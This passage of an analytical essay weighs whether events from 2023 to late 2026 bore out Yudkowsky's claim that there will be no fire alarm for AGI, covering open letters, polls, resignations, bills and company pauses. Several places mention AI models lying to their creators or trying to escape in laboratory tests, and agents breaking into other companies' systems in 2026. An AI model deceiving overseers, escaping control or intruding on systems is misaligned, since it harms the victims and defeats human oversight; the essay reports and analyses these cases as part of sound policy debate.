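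Tegmark thought people exaggerated the difficulty with China. He argued that the Chinese government had been stricter with its technology companies than the American government had, and that the Communist Party was terrified of a company building a superintelligence that could overthrow it. In his view, each government could therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest and then negotiate with the others. He wanted AI companies to prove their systems safe before release, as drug companies must, and he wanted governments to track large purchases of AI chips. Few companies make the chips, and the data centres that use them are visible from space.

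This would address competition directly, but Tegmark saw a limit to controlling hardware. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so he expected engineers would eventually build powerful AI with far less equipment. The number of companies that would have to agree has also grown. When the pause letter came out, OpenAI was the only company that Epoch AI credits with having released a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. By mid-2025 a dozen companies had trained or were training one, including three in China, one in France and one in Saudi Arabia.

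## Did 2023 refute the prediction? The competing readings

By the end of 2023, eminent scientists and the heads of three leading laboratories had warned that AI posed a risk of human extinction, governments had held a summit, and AI companies were still building larger models. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay drew opposite conclusions about whether these events refuted his prediction, largely because they disagreed about what he had predicted.

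### The case that the alarm rang

In 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote, "Looks to me like Yudkowsky was wrong and there was a fire alarm." The commenter added that in 2017 they would never have predicted that worry about AI could become so mainstream.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, made the fullest case for this view in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), two days after Biden signed his executive order. He thought most stories of AI catastrophe assumed that humanity would not be paying attention. In a scenario from 2022, for example, a virus made with AI kills about 1,000 people and a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, yet the public forgets the news as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Barnett pointed out that the open letters, the Senate hearing, the order and the summit were a far stronger reaction, and that they came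 when AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly touched the economy.

He could also point to a failed forecast from 2013, when Yudkowsky rejected the idea that people would take the danger seriously as AI grew more sophisticated. Yudkowsky expected the public to treat each breakthrough as it had treated Deep Blue's victory at chess, and the "same tiny segment" of people to go on worrying. By 2023 this was plainly wrong. But the 2017 essay allowed that more respected figures might speak up, so the failure of the older forecast does not refute the newer one.

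Barnett did not think the policies of 2023 were sufficient. He expected them to become stricter as AI became a bigger part of life, because people think ahead, often listen to experts, and would have years to study the failures of weaker systems. A commenter replied that a Republican president might reverse Biden's order and that someone less interested in the risk might replace Sunak. Sunak lost the election of July 2024, and Trump revoked the order six months later. But European and Californian rules became stricter, so the record to the end of 2025 is mixed.

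Barnett also forecast a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, for instance by testing them in rigorous simulations. No federal law required this by the end of 2025, but nine years remained in the forecast period.

His advice is harder to accept than his forecast. Because he expected substantial regulation by default, he wanted people to work on improving it, and he was sceptical of public campaigns. But several commenters thought campaigners deserved much of the credit for the response so far. If they were right, a movement that assumed the response would continue by itself would weaken it, much as bystanders make help less likely by assuming that someone else has called for it.

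### The case that it did not

MIRI, which published Yudkowsky's essay, conceded part of Barnett's case. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that policymakers and the public had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than its staff expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of 2023.

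He still thought that public opinion would have to shift further before the world changed course. MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication, and explicitly aimed to convince major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described its staff as more pessimistic about making such AI safe in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments. Bourgon called the policy work very unlikely to succeed, but preferred it because every other plan seemed worse. His reasoning makes the move easier to reconcile with Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, under which institutions that fail badly do not become competent after a shock.

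MIRI's Rob Bensinger, the main writer of its 2025 introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, drew the same distinction between warnings and action. He said that a large and quickly growing number of scientists were raising the alarm, but warned that even clear evidence of danger might not produce the political will to stop. One reason he gave was that economies would come to depend on AI, making it more expensive to shut down. If so, later warnings could achieve less than earlier ones, even if nobody felt embarrassed to repeat them.

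Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took a harder line in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recalled that people around 2010 used to say the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 AI models had done both in laboratory tests, and the response, they wrote, was "more or less, a collective shrug". The incidents took the least worrying form possible, since the models misbehaved only occasionally and in contrived situations. The developers also had a motive to play them down. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that there would never be "expert consensus" on what any single observation meant.

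*The Lemoine Effect* predicts that people will get used to the warning signs. A slightly more determined or more competent escape attempt by an AI would seem like old news, and a successful one would come too late. The name apparently refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. It allows that a shocking incident might wake the world up, but considers it more likely that none will come, or that it will come too late or lead to a confused response.

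The shrug fairly describes how people received most laboratory findings, but not 2023 as a whole, when the public's interest surprised MIRI itself. Requiring one observation to produce consensus is also a very demanding test, since climate scientists, for example, did not come to agree because of a single hot summer.

Yudkowsky seems to have become less confident. In 2017 he wrote that there would be no fire alarm, "Period." In 2025 he and Soares wrote that "there isn't necessarily going to be a clear alarm later", and that a minor disaster, a new invention or even their book might set off a cascade of reactions. The two statements are compatible, because an incident can frighten people without being an agreed sign that AGI is near, but the later one leaves much more room for events to change people's minds.

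Yudkowsky and Soares remained doubtful about what governments would do after a shock. Before Covid-19, some biosecurity experts worried about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Nobody has established whether a leak caused the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. In August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the American government was moving to stop funding it. Their counterexample is the attack of 11 September 2001. The United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attack, because some officials already wanted to. A shock may therefore lead to drastic action if people in power have a plan ready, but the action may not fit the danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026)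 reaches a similar conclusion and includes a ready policy among its conditions for a useful warning.

A simpler argument for Yudkowsky's side is that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, so people who heard one should not have to debate whether it rang. In February 2023, *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a post on LessWrong, declared that Microsoft's chatbot was the signal, but people who already took the danger seriously did not agree on this. One reader replied that the alarm had been ringing for years and that many people had only now heard it. Another found the chatbot frightening but roughly as expected, and doubted that anyone could use it to explain clearly why AI might cause extinction.

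MIRI's researchers also disagreed about dates. When MIRI polled most of them in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast put AGI 9 years away and the mean put it 14.6 years away, with one person forecasting 52 years. This disagreement supports claim 1 (no agreed sign) and claim 5 (murky timelines). It is weaker evidence about permission to worry, because people can have that permission without agreeing on when they got it.

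### A stale problem from 2023

Someone replied to the Effective Altruism Forum commenter with a scenario in which the concern of 2023 lasted about a year and dangerous AI arrived between 2025 and 2027. People would then dismiss the danger as a stale problem from 2023 until it was too late. The commenter accepted that this could happen, but expected concern to grow as companies released more powerful systems. The commenter took Covid-19 as a sign that worry may spike but does not rise in proportion to a danger.

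The evidence up to 2025 partly fits the pessimistic version. Public worry about extinction did not rise during 2023, and by the Paris summit, governments were mostly talking about opportunity. But officials kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and scientists did not withdraw their warnings. Attention to the risk declined more than the social acceptability of voicing concern about it. Because the warnings were louder again by 2026, it would be a mistake to judge the prediction by the mood of any single year.

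A related worry was that campaigners had succeeded too soon. In 2023 another writer on the forum, who expected AI capable of causing extinction to be more than ten years away, imagined that by 2028 AI would have brought benefits and some ordinary harm but no catastrophe. People would then remember the warnings as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that warned the world's resources would run out. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would be embarrassed just as the real danger began. The writer advised campaigners to admit that nobody knew when the danger would come, and to cooperate with critics who cared more about present harm, since those critics might look right for several years.

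Replies differed on how the public would react to a long wait. One person thought AI would still be doing such impressive things in 2033 that few would accuse anyone of crying wolf, and the writer called this plausible, even likely. Another thought impressive, useful and apparently harmless systems would make the warnings look foolish. Both could happen, because people can be sure that AI matters and still think it is safe.

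The accusation came well before 2028. In May 2024, Weiss-Blatt's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* called the response to AI a "technopanic" and examined the incentives behind it, while acknowledging that AI raised many serious issues. Writers had also accused campaigners of exaggeration in 2023, so this shows continuing opposition more than a loss of patience. Testing the crying-wolf theory would require finding people who once believed the warnings and stopped because nothing had happened.

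### Why safety researchers were not ready

In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a longtime LessWrong reader asked why people who had worried about AI for up to twenty years had no plans for explaining the danger to the public. They had written few accessible books, trained few speakers and placed few advocates in government. An obvious possible explanation is that they did not expect an alarm. If they thought nobody would listen until it was too late, they had little reason to prepare a public case.

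Some replies supported a version of this. Many researchers had once expected a fast takeoff, perhaps in somebody's basement, so persuading the public seemed irrelevant. But one reply doubted that this was still the majority view in the last few years before ChatGPT, or that it was the main cause. Under Barnett's post, another commenter blamed the politics of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety researchers distrusted government and expected nothing useful from it.

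The small size of the field is a better explanation. A former member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled noticing around 2019 that researchers on AI ethics and AI safety were likely to quarrel once the subject became popular. The institute had ideas for preventing this, but nobody had time to work on them. It had dozens of such topics, which together got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

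Some people had prepared for a surge of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who later organised the extinction statement, began to expect one in 2022 and moved much of his time from technical work to writing for a wider audience. He held back one finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4. Another researcher had expected AI safety to become mainstream, but not so suddenly, and regretted that the field had not prepared bigger requests for governments.

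Others rejected the premise. One reply cited sympathetic articles in nearly every major Western newspaper, British funding for safety research and the signatures of leading scientists, and argued that only someone who wanted strict international treaties at once could call this a failure. Yudkowsky's essay is in any case a poor excuse for being unprepared. He had told people to start work immediately and predicted that a general panic might be based on terrible reasoning, so anyone who believed him had good reason to prepare better arguments.

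### The wrong question

Katja Grace's account of gradually escalating concern suggests that the dispute is about the wrong question. If people seldom escape danger because of an alarm, whether 2023 was one matters much less than whether each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next to do so.

The 2023 LessWrong post *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* was an attempt to start a "respectability cascade", and its author volunteered to be one of the "weirdos who panic when everyone else is calm". *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, another LessWrong post from that year, describes two sceptics whose views had shifted. Gary Marcus still doubted that language models were intelligent, but he worried more about the danger because OpenAI and Microsoft had released their systems so fast that Google felt pushed to hurry too. Russ Roberts, who hosts an economics podcast with a more conservative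 audience, seemed largely persuaded after interviewing a worried guest. The post did not review public reactions systematically, and its two examples cannot show how common such changes were.

The same author feared that opinion on AI would follow the pattern of climate change, where about half of the American public grew more sceptical as the scientific evidence and expert opinion converged. The author had found it easy to convince lay people but hard to convince experts. A friend who had worked at DeepMind thought AGI was thirty years away, if it ever came, and suspected that people who worried about it had talked themselves into something like a cult. Some groups can therefore become more dismissive as concern grows, and with AI these might include the specialists everyone else relies on for guidance.

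Grace wrote that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". In the LessWrong discussion of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, a reader wrote that there was "remarkably slim" evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster without anything to create common knowledge.

Her account turns a yes-or-no question into one about speed. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 29 months after the pause letter. Training runs that grow fivefold a year become about 49 times larger in that time (5^(29/12)). One good rule can cover models of any size, so regulation can work without growing at the same rate, but a process of small steps succeeds only if it finishes before the danger arrives.

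### Permission or action

Underneath these disagreements is a dilemma about what "fire alarm" means.

If "fire alarm" means whatever makes people act, then no warning that failed to stop the companies, including those of 2023, can count against Yudkowsky, because such a warning is by definition not an alarm. Only action could refute his claim. The claim also no longer explains the inaction, since "they did not act because there was no alarm" now means that they did not act because nothing made them.

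If a fire alarm instead means permission to worry, the events of 2023 came close to being one. A prime minister quoted the extinction statement in a formal speech, and anyone nervous about raising the subject could cite two Turing Award winners. But this creates a problem for the essay's psychological explanation of inaction. Yudkowsky had written, "The reluctance to act is the reluctance to be seen looking foolish." If people lost most of that fear and still did not act, something else was holding them back.

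His defenders can reply that the permission was incomplete. Claim 2 is about saying that AGI is imminent and acting on it, but the extinction statement gave no date and included no request for action. A scientist who signed it in 2023 risked much less than one who left a good job believing AGI was two years away. Yudkowsky himself thought the inhibition was still there in September 2025. "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. This reasonable defence makes claim 2 look stronger than Barnett's argument allows.

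This does not make embarrassment the main explanation of what companies did, because a company that fears its rivals has a reason to continue even if nobody would laugh at it for stopping. Embarrassment more plausibly explains what individuals did. A student choosing a career or a professor choosing a research topic is not racing OpenAI, and these were the people Yudkowsky was trying to persuade in 2017.

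Resolving the dilemma requires measuring permission and action separately, using surveys of researchers for permission and records of training runs and laws for action. If permission rose and action did not, the essay was wrong about the remedy but right to expect little from institutions.

### An illustrative update

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the meaning of the prediction. Suppose an observer at the start of 2023 gives odds of 4 to 1 that Yudkowsky is right, a probability of 80 percent. The observer thinks that public warnings from leading experts have a 0.2 chance of appearing if he is right and a 0.6 chance if he is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these chances:

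4/1 × 0.2/0.6 = 4/3.

The probability falls to 57 percent. Companies and governments then do little. The observer gives this a 0.8 chance if Yudkowsky is right and a 0.4 chance if he is wrong:

4/3 × 0.8/0.4 = 8/3.

The inaction raises the probability to 73 percent, which reverses most but not all of the drop that the warnings caused.

How likely the events of 2023 would be if the prediction were true depends on how it is read. If it means that no event will make people feel socially permitted to act, the inaction that followed the warnings may be irrelevant, because competition would have produced it anyway. The warnings themselves may be irrelevant if the prediction is instead about whether people will act, since issuing a warning doesn't count as acting on the risk.

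| What the observer takes the prediction to mean | Chance of the warnings if right / if wrong | Chance of inaction if right / if wrong | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of permission and action | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| Permission only | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Action only | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Neither observation is much evidence of whether experts agreed on a sign. The surveys are better evidence, and forecasts in them remained decades apart.

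The calculation also assumes that the warnings and the inaction are independent, given whether Yudkowsky is right. They probably were not. If warnings normally work, inaction is more surprising after such prominent warnings than after none. Lowering its chance from 0.4 to 0.2 in the first row brings the odds to 16 to 3, or 84 percent. But many people signed because signing required little of them, and few of the pause letter's signatories expected a pause. Inaction after warnings like these is unsurprising whoever is right. Raising its chance from 0.4 to 0.7 brings the odds to about 3 to 2, or 60 percent. Two observers who start at 80 percent and accept the same facts can therefore move in opposite directions.

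### Loud warnings and takeoff speed

Barnett also read the 2017 essay as part of a larger view of takeoff, in which AI has no great visible effects until the moment it takes over. In a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had used the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe a small team finding a few deep insights and building an AI able to improve itself. Barnett thought this scenario, taken literally, now looked very unlikely. Commenters disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant. One said the basement stood for the claim that a few insights would be enough, and was not a forecast about who would build AGI or how smooth the approach would be. Another pointed out that single laboratories were now worth about $100 billion.

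Barnett's narrower point is sound, since the public could see AI improving for years before anyone had built an AGI. Concluding that people will also see the worst dangers coming goes further. Schneier drew that conclusion in June 2023, quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected merely annoying machines to appear long before belligerent ones. In October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) cited Brooks again for the view that the dangers will not be sudden and that people will have time to change course.

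Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Systems still too weak to be dangerous may not show any unmistakably alarming behaviour.

Another invented example separates the two questions. Suppose an observer gives a 30 percent chance to a hidden project that succeeds suddenly, 30 percent to years of visible progress with a sudden last stage, and 40 percent to gradual progress throughout. The events of 2023 all but rule out the hidden project, which raises the other two chances to about 43 and 57 percent. The chance of a sudden last stage has fallen from 60 to 43 percent. But the odds between a sudden and a gradual ending to visible progress are still 3 to 4, because the events of 2023 were equally likely in both scenarios. So the early, loud warnings show that some signs were visible, but they don't show that the last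 stage will be slow.

Evidence about the last stage has to come from how fast AI passes through the range of human ability, and the precedents conflict. One forum commenter read AI Impacts' data as showing that chess programs took seven or eight years to get from roughly the level of the world's 10,000th-best player to that of the best. According to MIRI, Go programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In 2023, another commenter proposed a similar test for general ability and expected superintelligence less than a year after an AI could rank 9,999th among the world's chief executives.

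## September 2025 to December 2026: louder warnings and the response to them

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became an immediate bestseller. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that someone had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds".

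A month earlier, MIRI had written that it could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. This range was at least as wide as the 5 to 20 years that Hinton and Bengio had given in 2023, which supports claim 5, that timelines stay unclear.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, it called for a specific policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google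 DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

Neither the book nor the statement seemed to change the public mood for long. The following year, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy observed in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that people had moved on from the warnings and were using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

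In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, most notably Hugging Face's. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The employees were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

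The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Fist and Khan write in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that the letter had more than 1,300 signatures and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it publicly. Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

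Zvi Mowshowitz collected explanations from people who had signed in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The policy writer Dean Ball had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI advancing faster than it was in 2026. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent. As with the pause letter, people with very different fears had signed the same text, but this time many of them were building the systems they were worried about.

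Competition was still the usual reason for not stopping alone. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that the danger was now great enough for a laboratory to stop even if its rivals did not, and that stopping would make it easier for them to stop too. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone does worst.

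Whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma matters a great deal for the fire alarm argument. Take the earlier example of five companies, in which each company that continues costs everybody 20, and suppose that a place in the race is worth 50 while rivals are racing but only 10 once they have stopped. If the other four stop, a company that continues gets 10 − 20 = −10, which is worse than the 0 it would get by stopping. If the others continue, it still does better to continue (−50) than to stop (−80). When *r* is the chance that the other four will stop together, the company should stop too if

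−80(1 − *r*) > −10*r* − 50(1 − *r*),

or *r* > 0.75. In a prisoner's dilemma, it makes no difference if everyone knows that everyone would like to stop. In a stag hunt, that knowledge could raise *r* enough to end the race. A public letter from inside the companies is a reasonable way to try, although a signature that commits nobody to stopping may not make rivals 75 percent confident.

### Coxon's resignation and Christiano's forecast

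Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out (The Ringer, *The AI Apocalypse Bracket*, 2026). According to his post, reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

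Coxon thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. According to *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI*, a commentator's newsletter (Quoth the Raven, 2026), he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought competition made restraint difficult without wider coordination.

Claim 2 is that people will never be able to call AGI imminent and act on it without fear of looking foolish. Coxon gave a date and left his job, so his case is a better test of the claim than the 2023 signatures. His colleagues took him seriously. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there,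 called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Outside the field, the reception was less respectful. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, said he was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", apparently counting only his time at Anthropic. The Ringer held a mock sports tournament to rank the ways AI could end the world. In November, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) described a book talk where the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who worried about extinction had so little to do with people who protested against data centres. In the waiting-room example, *q* is the chance of looking foolish, and it had fallen a long way among AI researchers but was still high outside the field.

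Paul Christiano, who had defended gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky in 2021, also became more worried that autumn. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he estimated a 4 percent risk of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15 percent within three. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reported that he told a Toronto audience in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also said on a podcast that a takeover might come within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

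His warning is hard to reconcile with his definition of a gradual takeoff, which requires world output to grow 19 percent a year. Growth in 2026 was nowhere near that. If AI took over in 2027, people would have seen AI itself improve for years, as Christiano expected, but the economy would have grown at close to its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected.

### What people told pollsters

General unease about AI hardly changed between 2023 and the book's publication. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of Americans said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel "more concerned than excited". In Pew results published in September 2025, 50 percent said so.

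In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Five percent preferred fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to support, so the result is better evidence of the direction of opinion than of its strength.

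In 2026 data centres became the main political issue. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 percent said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity prices. In separate polls by Gallup and by YouGov for The Economist, at least 71 percent opposed a data centre in their area. None of these questions mentioned extinction, and people can answer them without any view on AGI.

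### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days, by the platform's count, and later reached 169 million. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, and it received 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 received about one million views in two days. Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's message was not obviously new, and that more senior people had given it at least four times since 2023.

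One explanation is a preference cascade, like the one in Grace's model of escalating concern, in which people reveal beliefs they already held. Another is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, and those it convinces repeat it to others. Both processes can spread true warnings as easily as false ones.

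People may also copy each other for good reasons. Suppose each person privately judges correctly two times out of three whether AI is dangerous, starts from even odds, and hears what everyone before them concluded. If the first two say it is dangerous, a third person who privately thinks it is safe should still put the odds that it is dangerous at 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, and so agrees with them. Everyone after that reasons the same way. A million people may then agree because of two people's judgements, and when the first two agree, they are both wrong one time in five. Economists call this an information cascade.

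The preference cascade best fits Coxon's colleagues. Hubinger and Benton worked on AI safety and had their own grounds for concern, and more than a thousand people in the industry had signed the July letter six weeks earlier. Most of those who saw the post knew much less about AI, so repetition and copying probably mattered more for them. The number of views is therefore weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

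Events also made his audience more receptive than Leike's or Sharma's:

- **Incidents.** The breach at Hugging Face happened after Sharma resigned and before Coxon did. It gave people a concrete example of AI acting against its developers' wishes, and it appears to have prompted the July letter.
- **Capability.** Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and most AI experts had all expected too little. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.
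- **Data centres.** Three organisations that track opinion found that a majority of Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Hinton and Leike had spoken out before this was a political issue, and Sharma just as it became one.
- **Chance.** A post can spread because the right accounts happen to share it early. With only a few comparable resignations, nobody can rule this out.

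Incidents and rising capability best explain why people inside the companies spoke up, since those were the reasons they gave. Anger over data centres more plausibly explains why politicians were ready to listen. Chance may account for much of the difference between one million views and 169 million, but not for the letter, which came first.

### Was it a badly reasoned panic?

Claim 4 is that any general panic about AI will rest on terrible reasoning, match the real timeline only by coincidence, and centre on relatively trivial dangers. The backlash against data centres partly resembles such a panic. Mowshowitz thinks people oppose data centres almost entirely for the wrong reasons, and quotes a complaint that protesters talk about water and farmland but hardly ever about AI killing everyone. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130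 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction.

But people who fear higher electricity bills are not reasoning badly and may not be panicking about AI. The September alarm was also about extinction, the danger Yudkowsky had in mind. It came from someone who had trained the models, after an incident the developer itself had disclosed. Yudkowsky had imagined a Hollywood film setting off the panic, but films came up only as a comparison, when Senator Bernie Sanders likened the response to AI to *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore scientists' warnings about a comet. Claim 4 therefore describes part of the data-centre backlash but not the warnings from inside the industry. Nobody can yet say whether the backlash or the warnings came at the right time.

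### What governments did

Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Sanders had already acted. In an August letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, he quoted their companies' own promises to stop if they could not keep AI safe. Mowshowitz reprints the letter, in which Sanders told them that the moment had come and asked them to pause. In September he and Representative Greg Casar put forward the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its summary proposed to

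- ban superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity;
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place;
- dissolve companies that broke the ban, and imprison individuals for up to 20 years;
- seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to support them.

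These terms are far stricter than California's fines of up to $1 million. In July, other members of Congress introduced two milder bills, each with sponsors from both parties. Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act as a federal version of the California and New York laws plus an emergency shutdown power, though it would permanently prevent states from making their own rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their models or cut off customers' access.

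The Trump administration was unwilling to stop the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" and warned of disaster if China won. But the administration was already controlling which models companies could release. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. No AI safety institute had been able to keep a finished model off the market. The administration did so with few published rules. It acted before the July letter, so the later warnings cannot have been the cause.

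The White House also sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing the most advanced models. It was nominally voluntary, but Mowshowitz expected companies to have little choice.

| Measure | Made or proposed by | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case limits on releases | Trump administration | Applied to several models in 2026, without a law written for the purpose |
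| Testing framework | White House | Voluntary in form; sent to companies as a draft in July |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Members of both parties | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Not law |
| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Anthropic | In effect, by the company's own choice |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | OpenAI | Proposed only |

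This is weaker evidence for claim 6 (continued failure) than the repeal of Biden's order was. American officials used real power over AI companies in 2026, and members of both parties wrote bills aimed at AI that escapes control. But Congress had not passed such a bill more than three years after Altman asked senators to require licences.

### What the companies did

The July breach tested the companies' earlier promises to stop at a dangerous threshold. OpenAI had promised in its safety policy to halt development at a "critical" level of risk until it had better safeguards. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models involved in the breach may have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm this. In August, OpenAI gave the critical rating to a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that the company locked the model down and took extra precautions, but that Altman still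 intended to release it soon. The model was on sale by the second week of September, so the rating did not lead to an extended pause.

That month OpenAI also backed mandatory national safety rules and four California bills, some of which it had not previously supported. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that if the company could not meet certain safety standards without slowing progress, it should put safety first. Critics pointed out that OpenAI's lobbyists had worked against regulation until then.

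Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the essay also laid out five things AI legislation needed to include.

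This was a real delay by a leading company while its rivals continued, which none of these companies had agreed to in 2023. Its effect is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic also continued during the delay.

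Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal the same day, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI could exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at each of *N* points in a text, its perplexity is

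exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. An agreed limit would be a minimum perplexity on some chosen text, which no company could go below without permission.

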